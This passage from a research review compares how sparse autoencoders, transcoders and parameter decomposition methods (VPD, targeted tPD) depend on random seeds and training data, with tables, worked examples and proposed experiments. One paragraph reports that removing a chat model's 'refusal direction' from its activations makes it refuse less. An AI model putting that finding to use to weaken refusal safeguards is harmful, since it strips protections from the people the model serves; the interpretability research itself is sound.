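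SAEs trained from different seeds overlapped less when they had larger dictionaries or more active latents per token, and overlapped more when they were trained longer. Paulo and Belrose take this as a sign that absorption is not the main cause of the differences between seeds, because absorption tends to get worse with fewer active latents and longer training, and both of those changes increase the overlap.

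### Which latents fail to reappear

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42 percent for Pythia, because the GPT-2 dictionaries were half the size and only their writing directions had to match.

About 52 percent of the latents in this SAE were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs with different seeds. About 10 percent were unstable and reappeared in at most 5 percent. Gerasimov and colleagues then removed latents of each kind, taking out four times as many unstable ones to allow for their lower activity. Removing the unstable latents still changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions only slightly, while removing the stable ones did far more damage.

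But the unstable latents were not just noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had directions of their own, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE divided the plane differently. Those 20 features were real and fixed, so a feature can exist even if its latent fails to reappear.

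*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) gives a related reason to expect this. It studies concepts that vary continuously over a curved surface, and counts one as captured if a small group of latents can rebuild it. Usually more than one group can rebuild the same concept.

The way an SAE enforces sparsity also affects its stability. This table gives some of the results of Gerasimov and colleagues on the same GPT-2 layer, where explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

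| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Keeps the 32 strongest latents | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Keeps the 64 strongest latents | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Learns a threshold for each latent | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The most stable type of SAE reconstructs the activations worst. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss under the kind of penalty it uses, so an SAE can make the same mistake across different seeds.

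Some of the instability is avoidable. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a change to the training procedure made SAEs with about 65,000 latents more consistent across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and trained a new SAE from them, with almost no loss of explained variance. Pooling would not work directly for parameter decomposition, because components taken from different runs would no longer add up to the model's weights.

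### Five runs of VPD

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the main VPD decomposition with five seeds and did the same for several kinds of transcoder on the same language model. They measured agreement by mean max cosine similarity, the average similarity between each unit in one run and its closest match in another. Two units may share the same closest match, but Paulo and Belrose found that most latents get the same score when matches must be one-to-one.

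| Units compared | Mean max cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, writing vectors u | 0.48 |
| VPD, reading vectors v | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one matrices uvᵀ | 0.28 |
| VPD, clustered components | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoders, usual loss | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual loss | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, end-to-end loss | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, end-to-end loss | 0.35 |
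| Untrained VPD, vectors u and v | 0.13 |
| Untrained VPD, rank-one matrices | 0.01 |

The end-to-end loss trains a transcoder on the model's final predictions, as VPD's loss does.

VPD's components depend on the seed. Vectors from different seeds are much more similar than expected by chance, but a typical best match is still far from identical. The average vector would not count as having reappeared under the 0.7 threshold used for SAEs.

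### How to read the scores

The rank-one score of 0.28 looks much worse than the transcoders' 0.81, but the two numbers measure different things. The cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of two cosines:

cos(uvᵀ, u′v′ᵀ) = cos(u, u′) · cos(v, v′)

If both vectors match at 0.8, the matrices match at only 0.64. The transcoder scores presumably compare one vector per latent, so the comparable score for VPD is the square root of 0.28, or 0.53. Alternatively, if a transcoder's reading directions were as consistent as its writing directions, the equivalent of its rank-one score would be about 0.65 with the usual loss and 0.19 with the end-to-end loss, and VPD's 0.28 lies between these.

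The rank-one score also suggests how the matches vary. The average scores for u and v multiply to about 0.25. If the two scores were unrelated across subcomponents, the rank-one score could not exceed 0.25, because a single partner has to match on both vectors. The measured score is 0.28, so subcomponents with a well-matched u tend to have a well-matched v too. This correlation can raise the average so much only if at least one of the two vector scores has a standard deviation of 0.19 or more. VPD probably finds some subcomponents quite reliably and others hardly at all, as SAEs do. The share of subcomponents with a match above 0.7 would show this better than an average.

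This calculation assumes that the vector scores ignore sign. Reversing both u and v leaves uvᵀ unchanged, so two identical subcomponents can have vectors that point in opposite directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compares SAE latents by the absolute value of the cosine, which would also work for VPD's vectors. If the published vector scores used signed cosines, they understate the agreement, but the rank-one score is unaffected.

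Unused subcomponents are unlikely to explain the low scores. About 74 percent of the subcomponents in the main run were not alive. If all of these had been included in the average at the untrained score of 0.13, the alive ones would have needed to average about 1.5 to give the overall average of 0.48, which is impossible because a cosine cannot exceed 1.

The transcoders' small size probably helped them agree across seeds. They had about 4,000 latents, with 16 active at a time, and Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs agree less as dictionaries grow. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders with 32,000 latents for their splitting test, but the seed comparison covers only the small ones. VPD had the advantage of training on about 26 times as many tokens, and longer training made SAEs agree more across seeds.

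The training objective has the largest effect in the table. Switching from the usual loss to the end-to-end loss lowers the score by 0.37 for per-layer transcoders and 0.26 for cross-layer transcoders. With the same objective, VPD's vectors score 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the transcoders' latents. This suggests that the objective matters at least as much as whether a method decomposes weights or activations. Decomposing weights doesn't eliminate seed dependence, though it doesn't seem to make it worse.

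A plausible reason for the effect is that the usual loss requires a transcoder to reproduce everything in a layer's output, including parts that later layers ignore, while an end-to-end loss leaves those parts free to differ between runs. This does not require the transcoders' errors to accumulate. The per-layer transcoders in the end-to-end comparison were trained one layer at a time, with the rest of the model intact, so they had no errors from other transcoders to compensate for.

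It is less clear that VPD's scores would rise if it also had to reproduce hidden activations. Ordinary VPD was already fairly close, with an error of 0.41 on those activations, compared with 0.33 for a decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues trained with an added loss for reproducing them. They did not publish a seed comparison for this version. Training it with five seeds would show whether the objective explains VPD's inconsistency as well as the transcoders'.

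### The argument from degeneracy

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the similarities between seeds matter. They note that neural networks seem to be highly degenerate: many different settings of the weights work equally well, which may be part of why training succeeds. They suggest there may likewise be "an entire space of optimal parameter components that are nonetheless mechanistically faithful". Other things being equal, they would like different seeds to give the same components, but they consider faithfulness closer to what a method should achieve.

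They apply the same reasoning to dictionary learning, as they have to. If degeneracy excuses a low score for VPD, it also excuses one for Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, so seed dependence is no longer a failure that parameter decomposition could claim to fix.

The argument has a gap, because degeneracy usually refers to different networks that do the same job, but all five VPD runs decomposed one network with fixed weights. Those weights can still be divided in many equally good ways, for at least three reasons that have very different consequences.

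The most harmless kind of disagreement between seeds involves directions that do not affect the output. Suppose that the activations entering a matrix are always orthogonal to some direction n. The matrix may still have weights along n, left over from its random starting values, and some component has to contain them, but the output is the same whichever one does. Adding a vector of equal length along n to a subcomponent's reading vector v gives a new vector whose cosine similarity with v is only 0.71, although the two subcomponents behave identically on every input. This kind of disagreement is not evidence against the idea that the network has definite mechanisms.

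Another possibility is that the runs agree on a mechanism but cut it into different rank-one pieces. Take a mechanism that passes a plane through unchanged. One run might divide it along two perpendicular axes and another along the same axes turned by 45 degrees:

| What is compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Single vectors | 0.71 |
| Rank-one matrices | 0.50 |
| The whole mechanism | 1.00 |

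If the network always needs both pieces of a mechanism together, VPD's penalties do not favour one way of dividing the mechanism over the other, so the subcomponents are partly arbitrary even though the mechanism they add up to is not.

If runs differ mainly because subcomponents rotate within the same mechanisms, clustering the subcomponents should bring the runs back into agreement. Clustering raises VPD's score only from 0.28 to 0.32. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the clustering was untuned and may combine the wrong subcomponents. Work on activations suggests that larger units help only in some cases. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tests a relative of the SAE whose units are blocks of several directions. Across ten seeds, a single block almost always recovered certain shapes in the artificial data, such as spheres and helices, but recovered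 other shapes on only some seeds. The blocks that changed most between seeds were those whose features tended to split across several blocks.

The third possibility is that the runs divide the network into mechanisms differently, and that each version is equally short and passes the ablation test equally well. This would seriously weaken the VPD paper's description of components with all the desired properties as strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, because many incompatible sets of components would have those properties. Bushnaq and colleagues also write that parameter decomposition is in a sense "letting the network itself tell us" the form of its computation. If many decompositions are equally good, part of the form it finds would depend on the seed.

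If different seeds gave different components, this would also weaken the proposed solution to the problem of defining a feature. Braun and colleagues define features in terms of mechanisms, but one decomposition could contain a mechanism for "cat or car" while an equally good one did not, and there would be no way to tell whether the network has that mechanism. Paulo and Belrose reached a similar position on SAEs. They recommend treating SAE latents as a useful way to divide activation space, not as a list of the features the model truly uses.

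Even if different seeds gave different components, some findings would still hold. If removing a certain part of the weights leaves a prediction unchanged, that remains true however another run divides the same weights. But researchers could no longer justify claiming, for instance, that the network has exactly one mechanism for a task.

### Whether the runs are equally good

The argument from degeneracy also assumes that the runs reached equally good solutions. The components could instead differ because training stopped at different imperfect solutions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* proves a result for SAEs that helps to separate these two explanations. Besides conditions on the data and the loss, the result requires that all the best solutions contain the same latents, up to their order, and that training gets close to a best solution. When runs disagree under otherwise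 equal conditions, at least one of these two requirements has failed, but the disagreement does not show which.

Any differences between seeds may come from imperfect training. The main VPD run breaks down under a long adversarial search, so it is not an optimal and fully faithful decomposition. In the toy models of superposition, where the mechanisms were known, SPD recovered them almost perfectly, and any two runs that did so would also have closely matched each other. The ablation test and the minimality penalty can therefore be enough to determine the components in a simple network.

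An experimenter could compare the final losses of the five runs, including their losses under a fresh adversarial search. If the losses differ noticeably, the runs are not equally good, and better training might bring them closer together. If the losses are the same, the experimenter could average two matched decompositions and resume training from the average. Returning to one of the originals would suggest separate solutions with a barrier between them, while settling stably between them would suggest the continuous space of solutions that Bushnaq and colleagues have in mind.

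Another control would be to decompose a language model with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues did this with SAEs and found that most of the stable latents disappeared, although automatic descriptions of latents could still score well. The baselines in the VPD table instead come from untrained decompositions of a trained model. If VPD also scored about 0.5 on a random model, its agreement across seeds on the trained model would not be evidence of learned structure.

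### Comparing components by function

Cosine similarity treats every direction as equally important, so it cannot separate harmless differences from serious ones. A simple improvement is to weight each direction by how much the activations vary along it, as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they compare attention heads. Applying this weighting to the reading vectors from different seeds would remove the effect of directions along which the activations don't vary.

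Another test is whether matched units are active on the same inputs. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) applies it to SAEs on a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die, correlating the activity of matched latents across patients. For VPD, an experimenter could correlate causal importances across tokens. Two subcomponents with quite different vectors but nearly identical importances would probably have the same function. To confirm this, the experimenter could remove each from the original weights and compare how the predictions change.

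Agreement between seeds has to be measured on individual components. Every successful decomposition preserves the output of the same network, so the outputs will agree even if the components differ. Broad summaries can also agree when the components differ. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve physics equations and finds an average similarity of only about 0.35 between SAEs with different seeds. It also finds that a measure of how localised the latents' causal effects are is stable across seeds of the physics network. This doesn't show that SAEs with different seeds find the same latents, because the SAE's seed wasn't what varied, and two sets of latents can be equally localised without doing the same things.

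Parameter decomposition allows a more direct test than SAEs do. On a given input, one can add up all the subcomponents of a matrix that a run marks as important. The sum is the part of the matrix that, according to that run, the network needs on this input, and it does not depend on how the run divides that part into pieces. Comparing these sums between seeds, with directions weighted by the activations, would separate the explanations above:

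| Sums for each input | Single components | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree in function | Cosine similarity understated the agreement |
| Agree | Disagree | The runs divide the same machinery differently |
| Disagree | Disagree | The runs disagree about which weights the network needs |

The last outcome would be the most damaging because it would affect the claim that a decomposition identifies the weights the model uses on an input, as well as any claim about separate mechanisms.

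A smaller test would be to check whether the case studies' findings recur across seeds. The analysis of attention to the previous token depends on one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent from the main run. If each of the other four runs contains a pair with the same effect, the finding is probably about the network, even if the vectors have low cosine similarity across runs. The same check on the subcomponent that seems to combine gender with scientific contexts would show whether VPD's losses regularly produce that mixture or whether it was an accident of one seed.

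## How the components depend on the dataset

The five VPD runs in the seed comparison all used the same text. An SAE learns only from the activations its training text produces, so changing the text can change its latents. Parameter decomposition divides fixed weights, but it also needs inputs to determine which parts belong together.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on different text

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One learned from the Pile and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both had 32,768 latents, 400 million training tokens and the same settings. Each explained more of the variance on its own kind of text:

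| Training text | Variance explained on chats | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

These differences are modest, but a more specific test showed a much larger one. Chat models have a "refusal direction", the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Removing it from the activations makes a model refuse less often. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate this direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE. The best chat latent responded to the end of harmful requests, while the closest Pile latent seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, such as the word "bomb".

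The training text even mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on chat data using activations from the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile using activations from the chat model.

Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are so rare in the Pile that an SAE with about 32,000 latents is too small to include one for them. They trained only one SAE for each combination of text and model, so some of the difference may come from the random seed. But the difference is large, and the base-model result is in the same direction.

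Text can also make an SAE look informative about a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent from passages that activated it, then used the description to pick out other activating tokens. For the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained original. They worked no better than chance in a control where each occurrence of a token entered the network as a new random vector.

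The scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models. In the larger ones, the range of tokens that latents responded to was more revealing. The latents of random networks usually responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those of trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore leave open that SAEs learn something from trained networks, but conclude that good average scores for descriptions can't establish that they do. They suggest that the text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or that random layers may make activations sparser. Their toy models gave some support to both ideas.

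Part of the evidence for VPD's subcomponents is that a language model can tell what their activating passages have in common. Some of that success could reflect patterns in the text rather than the network. The ablation test is less affected by this problem because it measures changes in the network's output.

### Where data enters a parameter decomposition

The requirement that components add up to the weights does not depend on data, because APD's faithfulness loss and VPD's penalty on the delta component use only the weight matrices. The rest of the training objective, which determines how the weights are split into components, depends almost entirely on inputs.

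The decomposed network's outputs have to match the original's only on the inputs used in training. Braun and colleagues define minimality by the network's behaviour "on its training distribution". VPD tests the output under random and adversarial masks on batches of training text, so a component can pass every test and still damage the output on other text.

The network that predicts causal importances is also trained on this text. If it receives unfamiliar activations, it will still output a number between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent, but the accuracy of those numbers was never tested during training.

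The penalties depend on how often the network needs each subcomponent and which ones it needs together. If the network needs each of two mergeable mechanisms on 1 percent of tokens, then by the earlier estimate VPD's penalties favour separating them when less than about 16 percent of their uses overlap. If 5 percent of their uses overlap in general text but 30 percent do in computer code, the penalties favour two subcomponents on general text and one on code. The later clustering step also depends on the dataset, because it groups subcomponents by how often they occur together.

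Rarity by itself should matter less in parameter decomposition than in an SAE. If the network needs a mechanism on a fraction f of tokens, leaving it out raises the average reconstruction loss in proportion to f, and marking it as important raises the minimality penalty in proportion to f as well. The trade-off between these two terms therefore doesn't depend on f. In an SAE with a full dictionary, a rare concept also has to displace a more common one. The main VPD run, however, left about three quarters of its subcomponents unused, so it had room for rare mechanisms.

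The training data still has to include inputs that use each mechanism. The main run covered about 13 billion token positions, so a mechanism needed once per million tokens would have come up about 13,000 times, but one needed once per billion tokens only about 13 times. This suggests that common mechanisms are mainly at risk when what occurs together in the data changes, while very rare ones may not get enough training to become separate components.

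### One matrix, two decompositions

A small example, not taken from the papers, shows that data can change the components even when the weights are fixed and the decomposition is perfect. Take two perpendicular reading directions v₁ and v₂ of length 1, and let

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ

If every input in a dataset lies along v₁ or v₂, these two components are ideal, because each input needs only one. Now suppose that a second dataset contains only inputs along v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂. Every input would need both components. But the same matrix is also

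W = ½(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + ½(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ

and with this division, each input in the second dataset needs only one component. The other component's activation is zero, so no mask can expose a fault. Both decompositions are faithful and minimal on their own data, yet no component of one matches a component of the other.

If the network's later layers treat u₁ and u₂ separately, most people would prefer the original components on either dataset, but the loss has no term for that preference. A broad dataset avoids the problem here only because it includes inputs where v₁ occurs without v₂.

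Goodfire's researchers claim that dictionary methods describe the structure of the dataset more than the network's computations. Unlike SAE latents, parameter components are pieces of the network's own weights, but how the weights are divided into pieces also partly reflects the dataset.

### Weights that the data never exercise

An SAE that wasn't trained on a concept may have no latent for it, which leaves the concept in the reconstruction error. In a parameter decomposition, the weights for an unseen mechanism have to go into some component. The choice of component doesn't affect the output on the training text (see the discussion of seeds), but it can affect the output on other text.

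Suppose that the matrix contains u_A v_Aᵀ, which the data exercise, and u_N nᵀ, which they don't, because the direction n never occurs in the training activations. The decomposition could keep these as they are, or it could use

u_A(v_A + n)ᵀ and (u_N − u_A)nᵀ

which have the same sum. Someone who deletes the component that reads v_A + n would see the expected effect on familiar text, but on an input containing n, the deletion would also remove u_A from the output, even though mechanism A was not involved.

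The components' dependence on the dataset is a problem for anyone who wants to edit a model without side effects or find behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. Bushnaq and colleagues criticise activation-based methods for making it hard to predict what a network will do on data from outside the distribution studied. Parameter decomposition has the advantage of keeping the complete weights, but its training doesn't check how they should be divided for such data.

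The penalty on the delta component doesn't solve this. It encourages the subcomponents to contain the unused weights, but a subcomponent can contain them and still have an importance of 0 on every training input. Such a subcomponent adds nothing to the minimality or frequency penalties, however many unrelated things it contains.

Very narrow data can also lead training to build new circuits in idle components, as Christensen and Smith found with their two sentences in GPT-2 small. Training often kept more subcomponents active than necessary in one layer, usually the last, so that the other layers could be very sparse. For "Tiger Woods plays golf", a few rank-one pieces in the last layer could produce the right tokens, and idle components could make the total match the original weights. With more data, those pieces would disrupt the output on many other examples.

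### Targeted parameter decomposition

Antoine Vigouroux, a researcher at the training programme MATS, and Sharkey use the dependence on data deliberately. Their paper, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), introduces targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), which decomposes only the mechanisms that a network uses on chosen inputs. These inputs can be as narrow as one prompt or as broad as a programming language.

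Each training step uses a batch of target inputs and a batch of ordinary text from the model's training distribution. As in VPD, each matrix has rank-one subcomponents and a delta component that makes the sum exact. But tPD does not require the delta component to be small. It serves as a high-rank catch-all for everything that the target inputs don't need, and the masks treat it differently in the two batches:

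| Batch | Mask of the catch-all | Masks of the subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Target inputs | Anywhere from 0 to 1, chosen to do the most damage | From the importance to 1, chosen to do the most damage |
| Ordinary text | Always 1 | From the importance to 1, chosen at random |

The subcomponents have to reproduce the output on target inputs whether or not the catch-all is present. On ordinary text, the catch-all is always present, and removing unimportant subcomponents must not harm the output. The minimality penalty applies to the subcomponents in both batches but never to the catch-all. A mechanism used only on ordinary text therefore moves into the catch-all, where it adds no penalty.

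One of SPD's toy models shows why the ordinary text is necessary. The model has five features, two dimensions and an added identity matrix. When Vigouroux and Sharkey ran SPD with feature 2 as the only input, the components were correct for that feature but arbitrary for the other four, and many dead components had nonzero weights. By contrast, tPD found one clean subcomponent in each matrix.

In the identity matrix, though, that subcomponent covered only the part that feature 2 uses. With features 1, 2 and 3 as targets, tPD recovered the whole rank-two matrix. The choice of target therefore determined how much of a mechanism tPD recovered, even in a network whose mechanisms are known.

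tPD also worked on the compressed-computation network with 100 features. With three of the features as targets, it found exactly three subcomponents in the matrix leading into the neurons, and they stayed inactive on the other features. It needed room for as few as five subcomponents per matrix, compared with at least 100 for a full decomposition, and converged in about 500 steps instead of 2,500.

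### Two prompts in the four-layer language model

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested tPD on the same four-layer language model as the main VPD run. Their targets were two short Python prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". They describe the subcomponents from two runs with different seeds as being in "strong agreement". The reading directions were especially similar, but the writing directions in the query and key matrices agreed less well. They plot the cosine similarities without stating the averages, and contrast them with averages of about 0.5 for full VPD runs. The comparison favours tPD, because two prompts allow far less variety than the whole Pile.

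They also decomposed the model on each prompt separately and looked for the 77 subcomponents from the joint run in the results:

| Match in the single-prompt runs | Subcomponents |
|---|---|
| "numpy" run only | 18 |
| "pandas" run only | 19 |
| Both runs | 32 |
| No strong match | 8 |

About 90 percent of the subcomponents therefore stayed the same when the target data changed. This is the most direct evidence so far that parameter components can be stable across datasets, but the datasets differed only slightly. The single-prompt targets were subsets of the joint target, the prompts differed in one word, and all the runs used ordinary text from the Pile.

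On the same two prompts, the full VPD decomposition has 1,708 active subcomponents, about 22 times as many as tPD found. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute the difference to merging. If two mechanisms in the same matrix are always active together at constant strengths on the target data, one rank-one subcomponent can reproduce their combined effect.

Each prompt has three tokens, and both start with "import", so any one matrix receives at most five different activation vectors across the two prompts. If these vectors are linearly independent, such merging could let five rank-one pieces, one for each vector, reproduce everything the matrix does to them. The 24 matrices would then need at most 120 pieces in total, however many mechanisms the network uses. A count of 77 is therefore not evidence that the network has 77 mechanisms for these prompts, although the tests on ordinary text do limit which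 pieces tPD can use.

A reply in the comments on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* suggests that very narrow data might cause more splitting in an SAE, since spare latents could represent "niche combinations of features". tPD's merged subcomponents are also combinations of things that occur together, but there are fewer of them than in a full decomposition. The paper also lists no frequency penalty, the term VPD uses to discourage merging, for the tPD runs it reports.

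### Editing as a test of narrow components

Merged subcomponents can still be useful if they are faithful to the original weights. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million non-embedding parameters, again using the two import prompts. tPD found 248 subcomponents. Removing those specific to one prompt made the model unable to complete that prompt but changed its predictions on other text very little (divergence below 0.01). When the decomposition used only the two prompts, removing its components had severe side effects.

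They also rescaled and swapped the writing directions in two pairs of subcomponents, one in an attention layer and one in an MLP. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and was almost unchanged on most other text. They tried the swap only on these two pairs.

The swap is good evidence that the subcomponents read and write directions that the original network uses for these completions, because tPD doesn't train for swaps. It doesn't show that each subcomponent is a single mechanism, since several mechanisms that always work together on the prompt could be swapped as a unit.

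### A submodel for CSS

A broader experiment targeted CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. tPD decomposed the four-layer model with about 7 percent of the computation of the full VPD run. It found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with VPD's 9,972, and needed about 90 of them per token.

Vigouroux and Sharkey then ran a model made only of these subcomponents. Its predictions diverged from the original model's by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on every other language tested. On English text, it mostly predicted "the". The subcomponents therefore contain much of what is needed to predict CSS, but far too little to predict other text.

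Many of the 1,638 subcomponents also matter outside CSS, so removing them all would damage other abilities. Some were highly specific. One was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing it worsened predictions on CSS without affecting predictions on other languages. Vigouroux and Sharkey conjecture that such subcomponents detect the CSS context as well as the surface pattern.

Another possible explanation is the training objective. A subcomponent for all indentation would also be important on Python, so it would add to the minimality penalty on ordinary text. If CSS and Python indentation have separate enough reading directions, tPD can lower the penalty by leaving the Python part in the catch-all. The CSS part would then look like a specialised mechanism even if the network treats both kinds alike. Running tPD with CSS and Python together as the target would help decide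 between these explanations, especially if the two parts recombined.

The catch-all can also contain mechanisms that the target does use. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network in which either of two attention layers could copy a number on its own. The decomposition missed many of the redundant parts, because the remaining parts were enough to reproduce the output. To look for the same problem in language models, they checked whether removing a subcomponent did much more damage to the extracted circuit than to the full model, where a backup might take over. They found preliminary signs of missing backups in the CSS decomposition but none for the import prompts. Minimality can also make a full decomposition miss redundant mechanisms, but there the penalty on the delta component discourages it from containing them.

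Vigouroux and Sharkey write that, in practice, researchers need target data that "splits the components of interest at the desired granularity". The choice of dataset therefore helps control the decomposition's level of detail, along with the minimality weight and the frequency penalty.

### Two datasets and an untrained network

None of the parameter decomposition papers discussed here decomposes the same language model separately on two broad datasets, or decomposes an untrained language model. Both experiments would help show which properties of the components come from the weights and which come from the data.

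For the two-dataset experiment, VPD could decompose the four-layer model once on computer code and once on prose. VPD's components already differ between seeds, so the experiment would need several seeds for each dataset as a baseline. The comparison should use the same held-out inputs for both decompositions:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Components agree as well across datasets as across seeds | The choice of text adds little to the existing seed dependence |
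| Components agree less well, but the important ones in each matrix have the same total effect on each input | The text changes how VPD divides the machinery, but not which machinery it finds |
| The total effects also differ more than across seeds | The text changes which weights VPD identifies as necessary |

It would also be useful to run the ablation test for the code decomposition on prose, and the test for the prose decomposition on code. If the error increased greatly, the components or their predicted importances would be reliable only on text similar to the data used for the decomposition.

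The most reassuring result would be that decomposing an untrained network takes far more subcomponents per token than decomposing the trained model, or reconstructs the output much less accurately. The small number needed in the trained model would then reflect something it had learned. If the untrained network needed just as few, and the passages that activate them were just as easy to describe, neither measurement could be evidence of learned mechanisms.

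In this experiment, the decomposition could look extremely sparse simply because a network at its starting weights often predicts nearly the same probabilities for every input. VPD could then mark almost everything as unimportant without changing the output much. Using random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, as Heap and colleagues also did, might reduce this problem. A loss that also required matching hidden activations would make it harder for VPD to mark most of the network as unimportant.
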